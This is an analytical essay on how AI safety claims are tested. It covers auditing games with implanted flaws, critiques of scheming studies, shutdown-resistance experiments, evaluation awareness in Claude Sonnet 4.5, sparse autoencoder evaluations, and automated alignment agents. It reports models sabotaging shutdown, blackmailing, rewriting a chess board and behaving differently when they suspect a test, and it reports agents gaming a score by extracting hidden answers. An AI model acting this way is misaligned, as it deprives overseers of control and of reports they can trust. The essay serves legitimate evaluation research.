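*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard for two of its three kinds of model: the auditor gets only one guess. One kind plays a version of the party game Taboo and gives hints about a secret word. An auditor can often work out the word from the hints alone, so a correct guess isn't evidence that a sophisticated tool helped. Researchers therefore need to measure how well the auditor does without the tool.

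*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and asked an AI auditor to find them. An auditor without access to a model's internals succeeded more often when the model stated its bias more often (a correlation of 0.79), so the success rate in such a game partly measures how openly the model states its bias. Realism had no consistent effect. One interpretability tool revealed less about gender-biased models that kept more of their original conversational quality, but more about race-biased models that were more accurate in their own field.

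The best protection is to implant the same flaw through several kinds of training. A method that finds the flaw across them is less likely to be detecting a side effect of just one. The flaws would still be artificial, though, and Anthropic warns that implanted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own.

### Lessons from apes

An auditing game can't show how often models develop a flaw, because the researchers put it there. In other experiments, researchers place an ordinary model in a tempting situation and record what it does. If the model blackmails someone, the experiment shows that the behaviour is possible. Researchers need further evidence to say why it happened or how often it would happen in normal use.

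*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals their developers don't share) often blurs these claims. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove his chimpanzee could use language, recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the animal, and that much of the signing looked like repeated attempts to get food or tickles.

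Their first complaint is that the field relies on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find many experiments without proper controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and drew conclusions about sandbagging when the models did so. The result is equally consistent with the models simply following instructions. In another, on cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though bad moves are also unexpected. Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's main finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

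The other two complaints are that researchers rarely state what would count as evidence of scheming before they look for it, and that they describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler explanation would do. In the blackmail experiment, the experimenters had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. If the model was playing a role, the result doesn't reveal much about how it behaves in other settings.

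The usual defence is that an existence proof needs only one example. One of the criticised papers, on insider trading by an AI agent, said it drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. This defends the paper well, but not other people who cite its result as if it measured a tendency. Evidence that a behaviour is possible can also justify precautions before anyone knows how often it occurs. A developer who learns that her model can blackmail someone knows that its training hasn't ruled this out.

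The criticism has less force against auditing games. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, which would be a serious flaw in a study of what models do naturally. But they were testing detectors, so they needed models whose underperformance they could verify.

The critics also propose a control. Shutdown experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to let itself be switched off. Researchers could give it similarly conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

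### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, described earlier, followed up these experiments by changing one part of the situation at a time and running each version 1,000 times. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or shut down.

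| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| No clarification, but shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

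The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement and a shutdown after the work was done should each have reduced its compliance.

The low figures in the table overstate the resistance. The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that looked at the shutdown script and then let it run would fail. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, although both describe "shutdown resistance".

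Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have ruled out self-preservation. Its experiment would have missed a weak preference for survival, because the team threatened to replace the model only after clarifying the instructions, when compliance was already at 100%. A more sensitive experiment would add the threat to the second version in the table. If compliance then fell from 84% to 80%, 1,000 runs of each version would probably be enough to distinguish the drop from chance.

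Palisade's later work suggests that confusion is also an incomplete explanation for other models' behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade's researchers said that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation".

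DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the experiment, and they worked less well than the team's prompts. Small changes in wording evidently matter a great deal, which makes the experiment a poor measure of a model's goals and creates a practical problem for anyone writing instructions for an AI agent.

One reader objected that confusion didn't explain the model's behaviour. He thought the model had worked out that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning, which could make a more capable system dangerous. One of the investigators replied that the model had reasoned this way about one task in one situation, and that he no longer considered the case evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown. They agree about nearly all the data but disagree about whether resisting shutdown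 to finish a task is an early form of the feared behaviour. More runs of the same experiment won't settle that.

In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been told to comply with the shutdown and didn't, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Those runs may be poor evidence of how a model would behave if it treated the shutdown as real.

### When the model recognises the test

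Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in one of Anthropic's tests, but suppressing its recognition of the test raised the rate of such actions to about 8%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report published with the model, gives a more complicated account.

The test had 100 invented scenarios that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to do something unethical, such as delete incriminating files while nobody was logging its actions. More than 80% of the time, the model said that it might be in a test. Researchers chose 14 patterns in its internal activity that seemed related to fiction or testing and suppressed them one at a time. For most patterns, the model then took misaligned actions in 0–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate for any pattern was 8–9%.

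The team also disturbed the model's activity in ten random directions, and the model took no misaligned actions. This control makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. It doesn't rule out that some patterns combined recognition of tests with something about ethics, or that suppressing them damaged the model's reasoning.

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the intervention to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. It therefore shouldn't be read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with no intervention, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, chance could easily account for a gap of two or three points.

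Two other tests gave different results. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 said every time that it might be in a test and never misbehaved. Suppression raised the rate of misbehaviour to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without suppression. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement and that the model had become better behaved for other reasons too. That seems fair, and the financial-crime result is the strongest evidence for it.

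The result also doesn't show that the model was scheming, because recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles. Developers would have a problem in either case, because they want to know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness.

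### What a clean result is worth

If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%, which would still allow about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

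| Test with no failures | Runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, research sabotage | 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| Sonnet 4.5, tempting scenarios | 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| Illustration | 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| o3, clarified shutdown instructions | 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clarified shutdown instructions | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

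The true rate could be far lower than the limit, or zero. But researchers would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single confirmed failure would show that the model can fail.

These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Gemini's 1,000 runs all used one situation and one set of instructions, so they are strong evidence about that prompt but tell us very little about others. Anthropic has described an older set of its tests as many similar variants of three core scenarios. If all the variants of a scenario succeed or fail together, the set is equivalent to only three runs, and the upper limit is 63%.

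The result is weaker still because the model can recognise tests. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognised 80 of the 100 tempting scenarios. Only the other 20 then provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes a situation is real, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 14%. It mentioned a test in every research scenario, so those runs would set no upper limit. The assumption is extreme, but it shows why adding more scenarios of a kind the model already recognises does little good.

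### Using a test to decide a release

A company about to release a model has to act on results like these. Bowman wrote of the planted saboteurs that he would "try hard to block broad deployment". His result was clear because he had found the model doing what the threat model predicted. An audit that finds nothing is harder to act on, because the company must also decide whether the test could have exposed the problem.

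Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said that it was in a test. In the passage that Willison quotes, the company says it doesn't trust the results to represent real situations of that kind. The problem has continued with Claude Sonnet 5, which says significantly more often than its predecessors that it is being tested. Its internal activity also largely distinguishes tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

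Taylor and colleagues decided in advance what counted as winning. A company could do the same for a release and also decide what would make a test invalid. For example, it could disregard a clean score whenever the model mentions being tested in more than half the runs. For Sonnet 4.5, that rule would have excluded the tempting scenarios and the research scenarios but kept the ones about financial crime. The company could still have released the model, but only by relying on much less evidence or building more realistic tests first.

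A rule based on what the model says can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test. When researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with testing, the model deleted the files. The company would therefore also need to examine the model's internal activity, and to use model organisms to check that its method for doing so works.

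## How sparse autoencoder research learned what it had got wrong

Late in 2023, many interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would let them read a model's internal activity. This was broad research, since they expected that ability to help whatever the danger turned out to be. It is probably the best-documented case of broad safety researchers finding their errors late, because some of them published their negative results and later explained what they regretted.

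### A quick measure with an unclear meaning

At any point in a language model, its activity on a piece of text is a list of numbers, x. The individual numbers in x rarely have a clear meaning. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in x, so concepts have to share numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z as closely as it can. Each entry of z is called a feature. Some of the autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models have about 131,000 features, but only about ten are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature responds to a single concept that a person would recognise, such as baseball.

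Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity x, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each one. An autoencoder that uses more features can reconstruct x more accurately, but the result is harder to interpret. Researchers therefore compared designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They also replaced x with x̂ in the model and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

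Researchers could compute these measures for every autoencoder they trained, so feedback was fast, clear and easy to get. But an autoencoder could score better while missing a concept that mattered for safety. Suppose one autoencoder loses 5% of the variation in a model's activity and another loses 4%, and that the model's representation of harmful intent accounts for 1% of the variation. The second autoencoder could have the better score even if it lost that representation entirely and the first preserved it. The DeepMind team later noted that larger autoencoders capture new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error does contain useful information.

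Researchers also scored how easy the features were to understand by asking a language model to describe each feature and then predict from the description when it would be active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from DeepMind's team, showed how the average of these scores can mislead. In one hypothetical autoencoder, most features could each respond to one particular pair of words, while a small remainder did nearly all the rebuilding. The average feature would be very easy to explain, but the explanations would cover almost none of the model's activity. Smith and colleagues suggested giving more weight to features that are active more often.

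### Seventeen months from first results to a change of priorities

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which set off much of the interest in sparse autoencoders. Within about two months, sceptics had proposed some of the tests that would later matter most. Nanda discussed the field with Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and others in a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The sceptics wanted researchers to use interpretability for some practical purpose and to compare it seriously with other methods.

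The sceptics also explained why a good score for predicting text could mean so little. Researchers get a baseline for these scores by disabling part of the model. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 closes most of the gap between that baseline and GPT-4's performance, because so much of predicting text is basic grammar. An explanation could therefore account for most of GPT-4's performance and miss everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of a large model needed to account for about 99% of its performance. By the sceptics' figures, if an explanation of GPT-4 accounted for less than about 98%, the explained part would perform no better than GPT-3.5. These figures were an attempt to state how small an error had to be, but nobody had checked them carefully.

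One participant suggested looking for deception with a simple probe instead of an autoencoder. Another agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but expected to trust an autoencoder's feature somewhat more. About fifteen months later, DeepMind's team published a direct comparison of the two on a related problem.

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's team said in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. Researchers found designs with lower error and showed that the method still worked on the largest models. But the team had hoped to learn whether autoencoders could make any activity interpretable. It later wrote of the first six months after Anthropic's study that "we do not feel like we actually learned that much either way".

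The larger tests were published close together. A study of unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) appeared in October 2024, followed by the AxBench benchmark in January 2025 and a broad study of probes in February. In March, DeepMind's team published its own negative results and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that other people cared about and that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting whether a user intends harm, including when the user hides the request inside a jailbreak.

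The obvious alternative was a linear probe trained on the model's ordinary activations. Such a probe can use any pattern that separates harmful from harmless examples, including accidental ones. The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to learn fewer accidental patterns and so do better on unfamiliar data. It trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

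The result was the opposite of the prediction. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team then suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little conversation and trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

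The team also trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activity, x̂, and these did worse on unfamiliar data than probes trained on x. The autoencoder had evidently lost some of the information about harmful intent, which the team couldn't have learned from reconstruction error alone.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders had an advantage in conditions that are hard for ordinary probes: scarce data, very few examples of one class, wrong labels, and unfamiliar test data. Autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods didn't consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said that promising results had misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong method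 to compare against. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, from DeepMind's team, were co-authors, so this study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's own.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group at Stanford, tested methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The detection score was the chance that a method ranked a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers while still writing fluently and following instructions. A language model graded concept use, fluency and instruction-following from 0 to 2, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a method that did badly on any of them did badly overall.

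| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

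The two autoencoder rows use the same autoencoders. Choosing each feature with labelled examples, instead of by its published label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the published labels caused much of the failure in detection. But a method that only counted words scored 0.914, and choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

Smith and colleagues noted that the unlearning study had also been negative. They said their own result was disheartening but wouldn't have changed their plans by itself. They changed their plans because failures had accumulated and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. They thought that if the method were a large advance, it shouldn't have been so hard to find important tasks where it beat other methods.

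A later case supported the same conclusion. The team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make it easier to suppress an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did no better than a simple steering vector.

### What the autoencoders were good for

Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. DeepMind's team discovered this during its own test, when one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this pattern and others like it before comparing the methods. This helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise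 have relied on the same patterns, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

Autoencoders also revealed that a model has internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person or thing. They helped one team discover the hidden goal in the first auditing game. Researchers using a related technique found signs that a model was planning ahead in its writing. They hadn't listed these features in advance, as they would have needed to do to look for them with probes.

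Some of these successes look less impressive because simple methods also worked. Marks, who led the auditing game, later accepted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the goal. Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find accidental patterns in datasets. DeepMind's team still concluded that autoencoders were worth keeping for exploring a model and debugging strange behaviour. It also concluded that researchers should spend less effort on lowering reconstruction error.

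### Whether the tests were fair

Marks disagreed with part of DeepMind's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that separated all of a model's activity into understandable features, might not produce probes that did better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers work better when they use only a few sensible concepts. He was glad the team had run it, but thought there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help with classification.

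In a related objection, another reader argued that a linear probe finds whatever pattern best matches the dataset's definition of harmful intent, whereas an autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts the model itself uses. If the model's concept is slightly different, the probe will score higher even if the autoencoder has worked perfectly. The reader suggested testing whether features could predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

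The team largely accepted that its argument was weaker than it had thought, and said it was now much more confused about whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda replied to Marks that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against the method, whatever the cause. The gap is a good reason to use probes for that task, but a weaker reason to think the autoencoders failed to find the model's concepts.

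More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged AxBench because they thought its labels put autoencoders at an unfair disadvantage. Wu and colleagues had already warned that poor labels were partly responsible for the results. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features using the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in most posts tagged "baseball", and in few others, got the label "baseball". With these labels, steering in several subject areas worked almost as well as light fine-tuning had in the original benchmark, though prompting remained better.

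This suggests that AxBench gave a partial false negative. But the new test is easier in one way. For each site, Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags, and they screened the features for signs that they could affect the model's output, though leaving out that screening made only a modest difference. AxBench started from a concept and measured how well each method could produce it. The newer result shows that some features steer well and have accurate labels, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

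### Gao's case for measuring understanding directly

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, draws a different lesson in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work and says that this research already has surprisingly good feedback loops. He argues that full understanding can't be defined exactly, but the same is true of AGI, and people who build more capable AI have made rapid progress by improving on imperfect measures.

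Gao proposes two kinds of measure. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use the explanation to predict the feature's activity, put the predicted values into the model, and see whether it still performs as well. To test an explanation of a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out some behaviour, they can alter everything the explanation implies is irrelevant and see whether performance falls. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions he knows of, so researchers have to use weaker versions and gradually make them stricter. This creates a bad incentive, because a stricter test makes a paper's results look less impressive. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

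His best example is a paper he co-wrote, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their connections to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then measured the size of the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text.

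For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the task error at a fixed level, replacing each removed part with its average activity. The researchers counted the remaining connections and took the geometric mean across tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's parts badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

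The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records its type, and a later part of the model copies the type to the end of the text. A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The researchers tested this and the model made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

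That prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than the factor of 16, because it could easily have been wrong and concerned behaviour outside the original task. The circuit measure also has one advantage over reconstruction error: a small circuit counts only if it can do the task. But nobody knows how small a circuit has to be before researchers could use it to find a dangerous goal, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers fully examined only three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

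Gao's comparison with AI capabilities is also limited, because a smaller circuit for matching quotation marks is valuable only if it leads to something else, while a better score on a coding benchmark usually means that the model writes better code, which people want anyway. One critic of his essay doubted that such a circuit could lead to full understanding, since being sure of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

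The underlying disagreement is whether a method that will eventually matter should already be useful. Smith and colleagues assumed that it should, and Marks also thinks that if interpretability is ever going to help, even a vague version should help now. Gao thinks that methods that can't work on the largest models may still teach researchers how to build ones that can. Requiring early usefulness may lead researchers to abandon a method before it is ready, but without that requirement they can keep expecting the benefits to come later.

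### Checking at the end

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic often starts without a clear goal, as in its study of the "Assistant" character. According to DeepMind's team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the final result but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. Working this way lets his researchers pursue a discovery whose form they couldn't have predicted.

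The approach suits a project that reaches a conclusion within a month or two, because the check comes fairly soon. It would have suited autoencoder research less well, because researchers can always improve a general method a little more, which leaves no natural moment for a final check. The right check also depends on the type of claim. A claim about how a model works needs a prediction that could fail, which researchers can make once they have an explanation. If they claim that a tool is worth the field's investment, they need to compare it with simpler tools, which they can do as soon as the tool runs.

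### Success criteria that researchers have proposed

These disputes have produced several candidates for a success criterion in interpretability.

| Proposed sign of success | Proposed by | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The method beats well-made simple tools on a useful task, or comes close while working differently | Smith and colleagues | Benefits on tasks nobody chose |
| Predictions from an explanation can replace part of the model without harming performance | Gao | Dangerous behaviour in the parts that remain unexplained |
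| A very small circuit is enough for a task | Gao and colleagues | Whether a person can understand the circuit |
| Researchers can construct innocent-looking requests that the model will refuse | A participant in the 2023 debate | Behaviour unrelated to refusal |
| People can remove a misleading cue by switching off the features they judge irrelevant, without labelled examples of the cue | Marks | Whether a simpler method would do as well |

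The last row comes from an experiment in which Marks and others stopped a classifier from using gender to guess people's occupations. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would work on harder cases, though he still thought the basic argument for it was sound.

The first criterion has the clearest pass mark, which is the simpler tool's performance. Results on the second and third can improve steadily without anyone having said how much is enough, which was also a problem with reconstruction error. Gao's essay mentions a possible milestone, a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which could serve as a success criterion if he named the measure and the required score.

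### What an earlier test would have saved

DeepMind's team couldn't have run exactly the same experiment in 2023, because it used the Gemma 2 autoencoders, which the team released in August 2024. But researchers could have compared features with probes on smaller models soon after Anthropic's study. If the team had done so in April 2024, after its first six months, and made the same decision it made in March 2025, it would have changed direction 11 months earlier. For a team of ten, that is about nine years of one person's work. The real saving would have been smaller, because some of the work had lasting value. For example, Wu and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen both used the autoencoders that the team had released.

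An early failure would also have been weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers had given autoencoders a 50% chance of becoming a major advance, and that an immature version would fail a given test 60% of the time if they were going to become one and 95% of the time if they weren't. One failure would lower the chance to about 39%, and four independent failures would lower it to about 14%. But if all four failures had the same cause, such as poor labels, the chance would stay at about 39%. DeepMind's test and AxBench both used autoencoders from the same release, so their results could well reflect some of the same flaws.

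If the field had given up on autoencoders after one bad result in April 2024, it might have missed their use in the auditing game, published almost a year later, and some of the discoveries about models' knowledge. The sceptics in the 2023 debate were already willing to support a young method while it performed worse than simpler ones, provided that researchers made the comparison and eventually took the result seriously.

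The team could also have tested its hopes separately. In a later discussion, Nanda described three: that autoencoders would find things nobody was looking for, that they would represent concepts cleanly, and that they would break a model's activity down completely. Researchers could have tested the first by running an auditing game with and without an autoencoder. Comparing single features with ordinary probes gives some evidence about the second, and a probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity tests the third directly. Judging by the later results, the second and third hopes would probably have done badly in April 2024, while the first might have held up. The team could then have stopped trying to lower the reconstruction error and used the autoencoders it already had to look for surprises.

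## What happens when a success criterion is optimised

Sparse autoencoder researchers spent more than a year improving a measure that turned out to mean little. The risk with a better measure is that people who try hard to raise the score may find ways to do it that don't help with the underlying goal. Two experiments from Anthropic's fellows programme in 2026 show this risk when the feedback loop is very short. In both, researchers gave AI agents a safety problem with a numerical success criterion and let them try one method after another for days.

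### A score for learning from a weak teacher

The first experiment concerned how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. Researchers can't study this directly yet, so they use weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model stands in for the people and a larger one for the more capable system. The larger model learns from the small one's answers, many of which are wrong, and the researchers measure how far it outperforms the small one.

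The success criterion is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

All three terms are scores on the same test. The ceiling is the larger model's score when it is trained on correct answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method brings the larger model to 75%. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. If the method brought the larger model only to 58%, below the teacher's score, the PGR would be −0.1.

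PGR becomes unreliable when the gap is small. A one-point error in measuring the result changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.25 when the gap is four points. A more basic limit is that researchers need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling, and nobody has those answers when people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Researchers can therefore use PGR, like Cotra's sandwiching experiments, only on practice problems.

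### Nine agents and 800 hours

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The larger model had about eight times as many parameters as its teacher, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

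Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each proposed ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached a score of 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had some human help, because the researchers gave each one a different starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without those starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score instead of more than four.

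The agents performed worse when the researchers gave them a detailed work plan with a fixed sequence of steps. An agent following the plan went straight to a full experiment even when its idea was doubtful. Without the plan, it usually designed a small test of the doubtful part first, as Steinhardt advises people to do.

### Ways to raise the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to score well without learning from a weak teacher. Some relied on accidental patterns in the data that correlated with the right answers. Some did many runs and kept the one that happened to score highest, and some extracted information about the hidden answers from the scoring system. On the coding task, agents worked out the answers without using the teacher.

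None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the setup to block them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only if the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. That limit would also have removed most of the quick feedback that made the agents productive.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified these entries. The problem was simple and had known answers, and the people checking the entries could still follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify.

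Testing on unfamiliar data didn't always expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited accidental patterns also did well on test problems that were harder or came from another source, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, where they had found fewer shortcuts.

Even there, the agents could submit as often as they liked and see their score each time, so the test data had become part of their feedback loop. The 0.97 partly comes from choosing whatever happened to do well on those questions. To find out how much of the gain was real, the researchers had to test the methods elsewhere.

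Two of the leading methods from the chat task were also applied to mathematics and coding, with only their settings adjusted. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse, because it depended on the larger model already being fairly good at identifying the right answer, which it wasn't on coding.

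I find these results more impressive than the 0.97 because the agents had no chance to fit their methods to the new tasks. They also show that a method's score on one task is a poor guide to whether it will work on another.

The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the one Wen and colleagues describe had scored 0.78 on the chat task, and the method that reached 0.97 apparently hasn't had a production trial. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they got from Sonnet 4 was too weak, since they tried only one simple way of asking it for its preferences, but one trial of one method can't show whether they are right.

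### Ten alignment failures and a harder score to game

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used a success criterion that was harder to cheat. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in teams of five. Each team tried to reduce one of the ten failures mentioned earlier, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. Teams had up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training.

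An agent had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and it never saw the test questions. It described its method before it learned the result, so it couldn't change its explanation afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected anything that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. This is PGR with different end points. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is about 43%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

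According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark hidden from the agents, and they mostly held in audits where another AI system made up new situations for the model.

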